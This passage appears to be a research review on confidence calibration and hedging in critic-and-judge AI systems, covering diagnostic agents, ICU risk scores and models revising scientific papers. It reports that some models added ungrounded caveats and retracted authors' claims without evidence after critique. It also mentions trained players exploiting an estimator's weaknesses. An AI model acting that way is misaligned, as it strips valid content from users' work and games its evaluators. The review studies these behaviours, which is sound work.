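Hedges were much more informative here than on the MRI questions, where they predicted errors no better than chance, possibly because a long explanation gives a model more room to express doubt than a short answer does. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the hedging score over five runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in wording, so the hedges in a single explanation may be less informative.

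The score measures the density of hedging words without identifying which claims they apply to. The list of hedging words includes "indicate", so "the scan indicates appendicitis" counts as a hedge even if the writer has no doubt.

The score is not a probability either. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues gave the simulated patient no medical history, so it made up symptoms. The physician agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. The similarity of its diagnoses also fell sharply, but its hedging changed little. In the pneumonia cases, the explanations contained fewer hedges even though accuracy had dropped. All the signals still ranked right and wrong diagnoses about as well as before, but hedging and token probability did not reflect how much less reliable the system had become.

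A critic might be especially useful here, since it could object that the patient's account is inconsistent or lacks an essential detail. The natural next experiment is to run the critic on these cases and check whether hedging increases where the diagnosis is wrong. Adding a defender would then show whether the defender removes unnecessary hedges from the correct diagnoses.

### Repeated runs and the errors they miss

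Zhang and colleagues used repeated runs of the whole consultation to decide which cases a doctor should see. They accepted a diagnosis automatically if the average similarity across the five runs was at least 0.90. This covered 272 of the 551 cases (49.4%), and 98.9% of those diagnoses were correct. The remaining 279 cases included 49 of the 52 errors and 230 correct diagnoses that a doctor would also have had to review.

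Five runs used about five times as many tokens as one. Using ten runs raised accuracy on the accepted cases to 99.6% but reduced coverage to 46.3%. Changing the program that measured similarity also changed how many cases passed the same threshold. Each hospital would therefore need to set the threshold on its own data, and a threshold of 0.90 does not mean that an accepted answer has a 90% chance of being right.

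The method worked less well on 990 cases from published reports in ten specialty groups, where AUROC fell to 0.719. With a threshold of 0.85, the system accepted 32% of the cases and was right on 89.9% of those it accepted.

Some errors persisted because the physician agent kept making the same wrong diagnosis. In one patient with high blood calcium, it diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the cause was an overactive parathyroid gland. Physicians who reviewed such cases thought the agent had settled on a familiar explanation and overlooked the evidence that pointed to a different one. A critic that asks what else could explain the findings might catch such errors.

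Other apparent errors came from the reference labels. In one case, the physician agent consistently diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, and the radiology report supported the diagnosis. The hospital's coding system had no code for that condition, so the record listed diverticulitis. A critic that lowered confidence in this case would improve the measured calibration but make the answer worse.

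### The Angel and the Devil

*Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes DxChain, a diagnostic system with an advocate (the "Angel") and a sceptic (the "Devil"). The system writes a profile that separates the patient's acute problems from long-standing ones, then plans investigations and compares the results with its predictions. A judge labels each proposed diagnosis as confident, ambiguous or incorrect. For each ambiguous diagnosis, the Angel defends it, the Devil attacks it, and each rebuts the other. The judge then decides whether to keep, change or discard the diagnosis.

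Lv and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 heart-disease cases using GPT-4.1-Mini, adding these stages one at a time. The patients had about 14 recorded diagnoses each, so the system had to produce a list as well as a main diagnosis. In the table, precision is the share of listed diagnoses that matched the record, and recall is the share of recorded diagnoses that the system listed.

| System | Main diagnosis correct | Diagnoses listed per case | Precision | Recall |
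|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 74.1% | 6.7 | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| With patient profile | 75.4% | 11.0 | 44.4% | 34.7% |
| With profile and planning | 86.7% | 17.1 | 40.5% | 49.4% |
| With judge and debate as well | 86.3% | 13.6 | 48.2% | 46.9% |

The large gain in accuracy came from planning. Adding the judge and the debate lowered accuracy on the main diagnosis by four cases in 1,000, which is too small a difference to matter in a single run.

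The last stage improved the list by removing mostly mismatched diagnoses. Multiplying precision by the number of diagnoses gives about 6.9 matches and 10.2 mismatches per case before the debate, and 6.6 matches and 7.1 mismatches after it. On net, the debate removed about 31% of the mismatched diagnoses and 5% of the matched ones. If we treat each removal as an objection that stood, those rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63. Removing the same number of diagnoses at random would have removed about 1.4 matches per case instead of 0.4.

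It's unclear how much of this was due to the debate, because Lv and colleagues added the debate and the judge together, and the judge deletes the diagnoses it considers incorrect before the Angel and the Devil begin. They also print one prompt in which a single model writes both sides of the debate and the verdict, which would make the two sides much less independent than separate agents.

The Angel and the Devil argue about whether a diagnosis matters as well as whether it is true. The Devil is told to attack minor findings, symptoms with a known cause and conditions that nobody is treating, so it should argue for removing mild anaemia from the list even if the patient has it. The Angel should stress what could happen if doctors missed a condition. That danger is a good reason to order another test, but it doesn't make the diagnosis more likely. A judge that treated the danger of missing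 pneumonia as evidence of pneumonia would become overconfident in the most serious diagnoses.

The three possible verdicts also give the judge no way to express uncertainty. A diagnosis that survives enters the report in standard terms, without "possible" or "probable". In one example from the prompt, the judge should replace "pleural effusion", fluid around the lungs, with the lung disease COPD if the evidence supports it. This replaces a finding on a scan with an inference about its cause. The inference is usually less certain, but the report would state both in the same way. Lv and colleagues did not test calibration, so the better list shows only a gain in accuracy.

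### An opponent that has to find evidence

*Dialectic-Med* (Lu and Su, 2026) describes a system for questions about medical images in which the critic must look for visual evidence. In one example, a "Proponent" reads a chest X-ray as pneumonia. An "Opponent" searches for signs that would contradict this and finds that the left side of the diaphragm is raised, which suggests atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung. A "Mediator" accepts the objection, and the Proponent changes its diagnosis to atelectasis. The Proponent is a defender that can either argue for its first answer or concede.

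The Opponent describes a feature that would count against the diagnosis, and an image model scores how well each small patch of the image matches the description. The system converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the highest weights to get an "attack strength". If the attack strength is below 0.3, the debate ends and the current diagnosis stands.

Lu and Su tested the system with some of its parts removed. The full system's scores match those they report for GPT-4o elsewhere in the paper, so GPT-4o was presumably the underlying model. The table gives accuracy on two question sets, one about chest X-rays and one about radiology images in general.

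| Version | Chest X-rays | General radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.5% | 78.2% |
| No Opponent | 67.0% | 72.9% |
| Opponent without the image search | 63.2% | 69.3% |
| No Mediator | 64.4% | 71.4% |

The Opponent added more than five points when it could search the image, but without the search, the system did almost four points worse than with no Opponent. Lu and Su suggest that a text-only critic invents plausible objections, which then introduce errors. Clinical systems may face the same risk when the critic has no evidence beyond the draft and its own memory.

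How much the full system improves on a single agent is less certain, because the paper gives two baselines. In the comparison of the system's parts, a single agent scored 60.5% on chest X-rays and 66.5% on general radiology. In the main results, GPT-4o reasoning alone scored 65.0% and 74.3%. On chest X-rays, the full system scored 12 points above the first baseline and 7 above the second. Debate without the image search was slightly better than the first baseline but worse than the second.

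Accuracy on chest X-rays fell when the system accepted too many or too few objections. It was 72.5% at the standard objection threshold of 0.3, 68.4% at 0.1, where weak objections could force a revision, and 66.1% at 0.6, where the system ignored most objections.

The attack strength is still a poor measure of whether an objection is correct. Because the weights always add up to 1, they show where in the image the description fits best, even if it fits poorly everywhere. An X-ray without the feature will still have a best-matching patch, and that patch could get a high weight because the others match even less.

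Dialectic-Med also invented findings in fewer of its sentences (10.7%, compared with 18.4% for GPT-4o alone). Three radiologists rated how faithful the explanations were to the images, and the average rose from 3.42 to 4.33 out of 5. Removing invented findings gives readers fewer false reasons to trust an answer, but neither measure shows whether the system is less confident when it is wrong.

### A confidence formula that may always give 100%

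Dialectic-Med does produce a confidence figure, which Lu and Su did not check for calibration. Each step in the debate has a weight. An objection's weight is its attack strength, and a revised diagnosis gets the confidence that the Proponent states. A diagnosis's credibility $\Phi$ is the geometric mean of the weights that led to it. After one revision, with attack strength $s$ and stated confidence $c$, that is

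$$\Phi = \sqrt{s\,c}$$

If the Proponent is 90% confident in the new diagnosis, an attack strength of 0.4 gives a credibility of 0.60 and an attack strength of 0.8 gives 0.85. Strong evidence against the old diagnosis therefore raises confidence in the new one. This can be reasonable when there are only two possible diagnoses, but ruling out pneumonia doesn't by itself establish which other condition the patient has.

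The system then divides the credibility of the chosen diagnosis by the total credibility of all the diagnoses left at the end. In the published algorithm, each revision replaces the one before it, so only one diagnosis is left and its confidence is 100% however the debate went. The version that Lu and Su tested may have kept several candidates, because accuracy on chest X-rays fell by 3.5 points when they simply used the last diagnosis. In either case, the formula compares candidates only with one another, so two weak candidates would get the same confidence as two strong ones if their credibilities were in the same proportion. A calibrated figure also has to allow for the chance that all the candidates are wrong.

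### Revised estimates of the risk of death

Researchers marked the four diagnostic systems mainly on their final answers, but a prediction of whether a patient will die in intensive care is itself a probability. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026), a blog post for clinicians, summarises a study in which specialist language-model agents reviewed and updated patients' risk scores. The study used 1,607 encounters from each of two intensive-care datasets, eICU and ICU-2012, and compared the results with a simpler system in which the agents voted by a fixed rule.

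| Change with revision | eICU | ICU-2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with a revision | 84% | 56% |
| Average estimated risk of death | +8.1 points | +5.4 points |
| Items of supporting evidence per output | +1.26 | +0.55 |
| Outputs acknowledging counterevidence | −21.6 points | −7.5 points |
| Flags for unsupported claims | +1.4 points | +0.7 points |
| Running time compared with voting | 1.97 times | 1.52 times |

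The revisions raised the estimates but did not clearly improve AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate patients who died from those who survived. Of the 761 revisions that moved an estimate across the threshold for predicting death, 757 moved it upwards.

Yesil concludes that the agents overestimated risk, but the figures in the summary don't establish this. Yesil gives neither the average estimate before revision nor the death rate, and reports no ECE or Brier score. If the average estimate originally matched the death rate, the 8.1-point rise from revision would make ECE at least 0.08. If it was originally 8.1 points too low, the rise would have made the two equal.

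*Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit* gives some independent reason to suspect overestimation. It compared four language models with APACHE II, a standard scoring system for critically ill patients, and found that the models working alone tended to overestimate the risk of death. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, a study of patients with bleeding in the brain, models were moderately good at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, but their outputs varied substantially with the wording of the prompt. The paper advises caution in treating uncalibrated estimates as clinical risks.

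A more pessimistic estimate is also not necessarily a more confident one. Raising the estimated risk of death from 10% to 18% lowers confidence that the patient will live, while raising it from 70% to 78% increases confidence that the patient will die. The changes in the explanations are closer to the usual sense of overconfidence, since the revised outputs cited more evidence for their conclusions and less against them.

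Yesil describes the agents as debating, but the summary has specialists reviewing and revising, with no mention of a critic told to attack an estimate or a defender told to support it. The study is therefore better evidence about group revision than about opposing roles. The fall in acknowledged counterevidence suggests that a critic could help here by insisting that a high estimate account for signs of recovery. A critic that only warned of missed dangers would probably push the estimates up further.

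### What too much doubt costs

Clinical confidence figures can also err in the other direction. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) measured calibration in a system that helps people work out which course of treatment a patient was receiving. It compared a dedicated confidence score, ECS, with the language model's reported confidence for the same patients.

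| Confidence figure | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| ECS | 0.058 | 0.093 |
| Model's reported confidence | 0.278 | 0.195 |

The researchers used each figure to estimate how many errors remained among patients whom no person had yet reviewed. Estimates based on the model's reported confidence were consistently too high. The estimated error did not fall below 5% until people had reviewed 84% of the patients, although the actual error had fallen below 5% at 63%. A team using those estimates to decide when to stop would have reviewed another fifth of the patients unnecessarily. A critic that added doubt to every answer could cause the same unnecessary review, even if it never changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

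## Revision after criticism that adds caveats without evidence

A critic can change the wording of an answer as well as its confidence figure. If the writer adds a caveat for every objection, the whole text sounds less certain, just as the bug-hunting reviewer lowered GPT's confidence in both good and bad patches. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when language models revise scientific papers. Their experiments had a writer and sometimes a reviewer, but no defender or judge.

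### Counting caveats that have no source

The researchers gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers, all older than ChatGPT. Each model saw a single paragraph and a note about where in the paper it appeared. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each sentence of the revision with the original paragraph and looked for three kinds of *ungrounded qualification*:

- a statement that the results do not show or establish something
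- a doubt, limitation or missing check that the original does not mention
- a restriction to "the evaluated settings" that doesn't name them

Limitations that the authors had already stated generally did not count as ungrounded qualifications. To test the coding, the researchers planted sentences of known kinds in the originals. DeepSeek flagged 97% of the planted ungrounded qualifications and 6% of the planted claims and stated limitations. DeepSeek also tracked each of the authors' claims and counted a claim as retracted if the revision presented it as not shown or as true only in a narrower form.

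A caveat is "ungrounded" if nothing in the paragraph given to the writer justifies it, even if the rest of the paper does.

### From polishing to repeated review

The authors' own paragraphs contained 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. The table gives the rates for four of the models. In the review rounds, each model listed the paragraph's main weaknesses as a peer reviewer would, revised the paragraph to address them, and then repeated both steps on its revision.

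| Model | Polish only | Revise for peer review | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Claims retracted after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 1.42 | 1.62 | 1.44 | 18.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 1.87 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.2% |

Claude used extended reasoning only in the review rounds, so its first two figures aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

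One paragraph originally read "this network has better stability properties". After a review, the revision read "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". Repeated revision alone did not cause such changes, because their rate stayed at 0.07 or below after three rounds of polishing.

GPT-6 Astra's rate of ungrounded qualifications fell slightly after the first round, but only because its paragraphs kept growing. The number per paragraph rose from 4.6 to 5.2. Its share of retracted claims also fell, from 25% to 17%, perhaps partly because fewer claims were left to retract. By the third round, 30% of the authors' claims had disappeared from the text.

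GPT-6 Astra added ungrounded qualifications even when the request did not mention reviewers. It added 0.61 per 100 words when the researchers asked only for a scientifically accurate paragraph, compared with 0.77 in a matching run that asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review. Criticism mattered more than the stakes. The model retracted 9.5% of claims when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns, but only 0.8% when asked to maximise the chance of acceptance.

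Asking a model to make its writing more compelling can lead it to remove caveats instead. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which two models were asked to make suitably hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling". All 45 revisions went beyond the data, and the models removed hedges to strengthen the claims. The paragraphs and data were synthetic.

### Warranted retractions and redundant caveats

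Two doctoral students checked some of GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, and that 13 of those were warranted and one was unnecessary. In one warranted case, the authors had explained a result by saying that some datasets were simpler. The model's reply was that the comparison didn't separate text length from the texts' other features, and the paper never separated them.

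The model made an unnecessary change when it wrote, about summaries from the journal *eLife*, that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". It had not seen the paper's readability scores, which confirmed that these summaries simplified the research more.

The students also judged 60 ungrounded qualifications written by three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. Most of the caveats therefore gave a careful reader no new information, like the generic hedges that lose marks under the five-level clinical rubric.

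AI reviewers gave higher scores to revisions with added qualifications, even when they were ungrounded. When Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the ungrounded qualifications, two reviewer models lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 on a ten-point scale. Some of that drop may be due to lost content, since the drop was only 0.41 for the revisions that lost the fewest words.

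*Style over Substance?* (2026) reports the opposite result, that adding hedges to confidently worded papers lowered the scores from all three of its reviewer models. That study used word lists to insert the hedges, whereas most of GPT-6 Astra's caveats were full statements about what the evidence did not show. Liao and colleagues had also told their reviewers to check whether claims matched the evidence. A judge with similar instructions might prefer a draft with more caveats even when they add nothing.

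### Why an objection without evidence becomes a caveat

A critic can say that a paragraph "does not rule out other explanations" about almost any claim, right or wrong, without looking anything up. The writer can respond by supplying evidence or by weakening the claim. Liao and colleagues forbade new results, analyses and citations in the review rounds, so the writer could do little to satisfy the reviewer except weaken the claim. The experiment's design therefore produced some of the extra caveats, as the researchers acknowledge. It doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra retracted a quarter of the claims while Claude Opus 5.5 retracted hardly any.

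Banning caveats can lead a writer to invent evidence. In Chang's test with business reports, an instruction to avoid defensive writing cut unnecessary defensive statements from 59 to 7, but unsupported facts rose from 2 to 51. Telling the writer to ignore any doubt that was not in the draft left one defensive statement, compared with two for the full system with a reviewer and a filter. If fewer caveats were the only aim, removing the critic would be the simplest solution, but that would also remove its valid objections.

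Another solution is to check each objection against evidence. In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI reviews of scientific papers. In reviews from a system built to find as many problems as possible, 96.3% of the criticisms had not been upheld, narrowed or rejected after a check. The researchers' own system collects the strongest evidence for and against each criticism before deciding whether to keep it.

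On 271 papers, checking the evidence cut the share of reviews containing a major criticism that should have been removed or narrowed from 15.5% to 8.1%. Using the same amount of computation for further searching raised it to 17.3%. In a test with planted faults, the evidence-checking system found nearly as many faults as the search-only system (95.8% versus 96.7%) and raised false concerns about far fewer of the clean versions (3.3% versus 10.8%). However, the judges in the main comparison were all OpenAI models, and they often disagreed about which criticisms were major.

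### What a defender might prevent

A defender could have supplied the *eLife* readability scores, so that the claim needed no caveat. It could also have pointed out that the text already stated a restriction, which would make a second one redundant. It would need the whole paper to do this, because a defender that saw only the paragraph could not reliably tell the 16 warranted caveats from the unnecessary ones.

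The closest test of such a defender is *DIAGPaper* (2026), in which an author agent answers each criticism of a paper with evidence from its text. The system then discards about 40% to 60% of the criticisms as poorly supported. But it only lists weaknesses and does not revise the paper. Chang's filter came before a revision, but it included no defense of the draft. None of these studies placed a defender between the critic and the writer and then counted the caveats in the revised text, so the benefit is still a conjecture.

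A defender may also give in to criticism. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) tested a system that writes replies to peer reviewers. Without the component that checked its replies, the system produced more generic explanations meant to appease the reviewers. The effect on quality was small, with the score for evidence support falling from 3.39 to 3.33.

### A critic that left answers short

Criticism does not always add caveats to the final answer. *Knowing When to Critique* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaCrit, a system with four agents. The first drafts an answer, the second assesses it without changing it, and the third criticises both the draft and the assessment. The fourth writes the final answer, which is the only text the user sees. MetaCrit has no defender, but the fourth agent can overrule the critic.

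MetaCrit's answers averaged 19.6 words on one set of prompts, where 0.1% contained disclaimers or refusals, and 25.2 words on a second set, where 0.0% did. On the first set, another method that had a model examine its own answers produced answers averaging 86.5 words.

The task was very different from revising a paper or answering a patient. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to continue two sets of short prompts, one about actors and one about gender and sexuality, and the researchers scored the results for toxic or hurtful language. Such prompts give a critic few factual claims to doubt. The researchers also searched for disclaimers using phrases such as "as an AI" and "I cannot", so they could easily have missed a sentence about what the evidence does not establish. Hou and colleagues did not report how often MetaCrit hedged on factual questions.

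Hou and colleagues found that crude criticism could make factual answers much less accurate. Adding the instruction "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to eight other methods lowered the accuracy of all eight on TruthfulQA, in one case from 76% to 18%. They attribute this to over-correction, but the wording may have led the model to treat ordinary questions as tricks.

### How hedges affect readers

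Four doctoral students read 20 paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra had either polished or revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. On seven-point scales, they rated the paragraphs revised for reviewers lower for ease of reading (5.05 against 5.75) and higher for effort (3.60 against 2.55). The caveats did not measurably reduce understanding, since the students answered every comprehension question correctly for both kinds.

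In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether hedges help people catch errors. An AI model had chosen puzzle pieces to match a person's descriptions, and only about 36% of its choices were right. The researchers showed recordings to 210 participants, who said whether they would accept each choice or do something else, such as ask the model to check it.

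Some participants saw the model's original messages, and others saw messages that precisely described the chosen piece. Two more groups saw the precise descriptions with hedges added to some of them. For one group, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong choices and none of the right ones. For the other, they added a hedge wherever the model's stated probabilities were spread widely across the pieces. In the AUROC figures, acceptance counts as high confidence.

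| Message | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 0.50 |
| With description | 79% | 57% | 0.61 |
| Description, hedges placed by answer key | 74% | 36% | 0.69 |
| Description, hedges placed by model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.55 |

Hedges placed using the answer key cut acceptance of the wrong choices they marked from 59% to 34%. When hedges based on the model's uncertainty marked right choices by mistake, acceptance of those choices fell from 87% to 49%. The second result is less certain because it covers only 13 choices and the researchers did not test its significance.

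Of the choices the model marked as uncertain, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all choices, so its uncertainty was a poor indicator of which choices needed a hedge. Participants also accepted slightly more of the wrong choices it left unmarked (62%, up from 56% with the description alone), perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as reassurance.

These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a critic must be. Hedges placed according to the model's uncertainty lowered acceptance by 16 points on wrong choices and 38 points on right ones. If accepting an error is as bad as doubting a right answer, hedging helps only when more than about 70% of the hedged statements are wrong (38/54). If accepting an error is three times as bad, the threshold is about 44%.

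A critic could easily fall short of both thresholds on questions that a model usually gets right. In the earlier example where 95% of drafts were right, only 14% of the drafts with a standing objection were wrong. Readers of medical advice may react differently from people judging puzzle pieces, but the calculation shows why adding a hedge for every standing objection could do more harm than good.

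### Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes

Clinicians who correct AI drafts also add hedges more often than they remove them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of notes AI systems drafted from conversations with patients against the versions clinicians finalised. In the sentences they reworded, clinicians added hedges to 4,803 sections that had none before and removed them from 3,135. They made the wording less certain in 3,440 sections and more certain in 2,516. The most common substitution was "possibly" for "likely" (71 times).

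Longer text explains much of the increase in hedges. The reworded passages grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, so hedges per 100 words rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0. The list of hedges also included common words such as "or" and "if".

Unlike a model revising a single paragraph, these clinicians had met the patient and may have known that the draft was too certain. They may also have wanted legal protection, which is how clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" in earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite. The study did not compare the hedges with the medical evidence, so it can't separate the two motives. Dermatologists' edits moved the notes furthest towards uncertainty, while endocrinologists' edits made them more certain on average.

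## Training a model to hedge through critiques and games

A critic, a defender and a judge add several model calls to every answer. If training could teach one model which of its answers a critic would successfully attack, users would get the benefit without those extra calls. Whether this works depends largely on what the training rewards. Rubric scores, like those used to train the medical model whose HealthBench hedging score more than tripled, reward a hedge only where a criterion covers it. Other methods reward calibrated confidence directly, or reward correct answers or debate wins in the hope that calibration will also improve.

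### Fine-tuning on critiques of confidence

In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a small student model answer 2,000 questions and state its confidence in each answer. GPT-4o, acting as the teacher, compared the student's reasoning with a reference solution and explained whether the stated confidence was too high or too low. In one case, the student had answered a yes-or-no question wrongly while sounding unsure, and the critique suggested a confidence of about 20%. The researchers then fine-tuned the student to write these critiques itself, given the question, its answer and its stated confidence. The method has no defender, and it uses the critic only in training.

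They compared this with two simpler methods. One, "self-critique", prompts the model to re-examine its reasoning and revise its answer and confidence. The other fine-tunes the student on suggested confidence levels of 80% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, MATH-Perturb has altered competition problems, and ComparisonQA has multiple-choice questions about single facts. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

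| Student and method | StrategyQA | MATH-Perturb | ComparisonQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained | 0.226, 0.612 | 0.609, 0.571 | 0.195, 0.628 |
| Self-critique | 0.238, 0.603 | 0.610, 0.578 | 0.238, 0.630 |
| Suggested figures | 0.193, 0.629 | 0.611, 0.562 | 0.193, 0.630 |
| CritiCal | 0.179, 0.644 | 0.588, 0.593 | 0.194, 0.630 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, untrained | 0.261, 0.559 | 0.480, 0.274 | 0.326, 0.598 |
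| Self-critique | 0.278, 0.541 | 0.516, 0.271 | 0.327, 0.602 |
| Suggested figures | 0.235, 0.597 | 0.467, 0.301 | 0.333, 0.578 |
| CritiCal | 0.176, 0.630 | 0.432, 0.328 | 0.333, 0.580 |

CritiCal helped most on StrategyQA. It did almost nothing for Qwen on ComparisonQA and made DeepSeek slightly worse there, perhaps because a question about a single fact gives a critic little reasoning to examine. Self-critique raised ECE in all six comparisons. Over five rounds of self-critique, Llama became steadily less confident and Qwen more confident, regardless of the questions.

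Most of CritiCal's improvement in ECE may come from better answers instead of better confidence. On StrategyQA, Qwen's accuracy rose by 3.9 points while its ECE fell by 0.047, and DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 8.3 points while its ECE fell by 0.085. A student that kept stating the same overconfident figures but got more answers right would show nearly the same drop in ECE. The percentages also imply that the test set has only about 230 questions, so Qwen got just nine more right. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the student learned which answers to doubt, but it was modest.

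Confidence estimates on MATH-Perturb stayed very poor. Qwen got 40% of the answers right after training, so writing "100%" under every answer would have given an ECE of 0.600, barely worse than its 0.588. DeepSeek's AUROC was still below 0.5, so its wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than its right ones. Zong and colleagues emphasise that DeepSeek surpassed its teacher, whose ECE was 0.526, but DeepSeek's ECE was already lower than the teacher's before training, and the teacher had a better AUROC, at 0.683.

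CritiCal taught calibration directly and measured it, but didn't compare its method with recalibration, which could have fitted a formula to the same marked answers. CritiCal's training may have an advantage over such a formula because it carried over to new material. Student models trained on StrategyQA did about as well on MATH-Perturb as those trained on maths.

This kind of training may not need a critic. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training a model's stated confidence without one. After training, the model usually expressed uncertainty instead of confidence when it was wrong. An analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it already had a weak signal of doubt before training but did not express it.

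### Rewarding a group for the right answer

Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, tried to produce informative hedges without rewarding them. Their method, collaborative self-play, uses three copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. One copy receives a question but can't look anything up, so it asks two helpers, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search PubMed. Each helper decides whether to search, then marks its reply as an "answer" or a "hedge". The asker sees these marks, but not which helper sent which reply, and chooses a final answer.

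In one example, the question was where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. The Wikipedia helper searched and answered that it came from the Forges de Pompey. The PubMed helper guessed Australia and marked its reply as a hedge, so the asker chose the Wikipedia helper's answer.

All three agents receive the same reward:

$$r = F_1(y, y^*) - \delta n$$

Here $F_1$ measures the word overlap between the final answer $y$ and the reference answer $y^*$, $n$ is the number of searches, and $\delta$ is a small penalty for each search. A helper that bluffs can mislead the asker and lower its own reward, so it has no incentive to sound surer than it is. The policy debaters who bet on winning did have that incentive.

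To train the model, the researchers ran the game 32 times on each question and grouped the runs by the sequence of actions the agents took. They picked the sequence with the best average reward and trained on the best run that followed it. Using the average makes the model less likely to learn from a lucky guess.

Eisenstein and colleagues analysed a simplified game to see when this should work. Each helper either searches and answers or guesses and hedges. A search by helper 1 or 2 gives the right answer with probability $\alpha_1$ or $\alpha_2$, where $\alpha_1$ is the larger, and a guess is right with probability $\beta$. The asker trusts an "answer" over a "hedge" and otherwise picks a reply at random. With $\alpha_1 = 0.8$, $\alpha_2 = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the expected rewards for helpers 1 and 2 are:

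| | Helper 2 searches | Helper 2 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Helper 1 searches | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Helper 1 guesses | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.20 |

In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither helper gains by switching alone, helper 1 searches and helper 2 guesses. In general, this is the only equilibrium if $\alpha_1 > \beta + \delta$ and either $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 + 2\delta$ or $\alpha_2 < \beta + \delta$. The better search has to be worth using, and the other search has to be either clearly worse or not worth using. If $\alpha_2$ were 0.75, there would be a second equilibrium, in which helper 2 searches with the worse tool and helper 1 guesses.

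The simplified game doesn't let a helper guess and then call its guess an "answer", so the analysis assumes part of what it should explain. Training also doesn't always reach an equilibrium. When Guan and Hou trained models on the prover-estimator game, the players settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

In the real experiment, the model learned when to search. The researchers tested it alone, with one search tool at a time, and compared it with the same model using only prompting.

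| Search tool and questions | Searches | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed, biomedical | 98% to 23% | 0.577 to 0.568 |
| PubMed, general knowledge | 98% to 19% | 0.112 to 0.235 |
| Wikipedia, biomedical | 97% to 18% | 0.423 to 0.538 |
| Wikipedia, general knowledge | 100% to 48% | 0.338 to 0.321 |

The model improved because it stopped searching the wrong source. But on an unfamiliar set of questions about obscure people and places, it searched Wikipedia too rarely, and its $F_1$ fell from 0.521 to 0.434.

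To test the hedges, Eisenstein and colleagues ranked questions by how strongly the model preferred "answer" to "hedge", then checked whether its replies were better for questions near the top. The trained model ranked the questions better than the prompted one, but slightly worse than a model trained directly to answer when it was right and hedge when it was wrong.

In another version, the researchers told the asker which helper had sent each reply. The asker could then judge a reply by its source and ignore the mark, and the helpers' hedges became much less informative. Little else differed between the two versions, so this is good evidence that the structure of the game taught the model to hedge. The reward did not include calibration, and the ranking test measured only discrimination, because a mark with only two values gives no probability to compare with accuracy.

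### Telling good criticism from bad

Collaborative self-play has no critic. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a critic that may be misleading. In their Critic-Discernment Game, a *prover* solves a maths problem and a program checks the answer. A helpful critic then points out the mistake in a wrong answer, or a misleading critic invents a mistake in a correct one. The prover isn't told which critic it faces and has to decide whether to change its answer, so it is both defender and judge.

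| First answer | Final answer | Prover's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | $1+\eta$ | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | $\eta$ | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The bonus $\eta$ rewards the prover for solving the problem on the first attempt. Every draft receives an objection, so the prover has to check whether the objection is correct.

After two rounds of training, Llama-3.1-8B improved only slightly at solving problems, from 49.4% to 51.7% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. It improved more at checking whether a given step in a solution was correct, from 55.4% to 67.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the training more than halved how often the model changed a right answer to a wrong one when asked to recheck it.

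Both critics were necessary for this. With only one, the model's self-correction was worse than with both, and on MATH500 it was worse than before training. The researchers suggest that a prover that meets only helpful critics learns to give in, while one that meets only misleading critics learns to ignore them. A model that resists false objections might also state its confidence more accurately, but the game neither rewarded nor measured calibration. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) has the same limitation. It trains one model to solve problems alone and to choose between conflicting answers, with rewards for correctness.

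### Rewarding debaters for calibrated confidence

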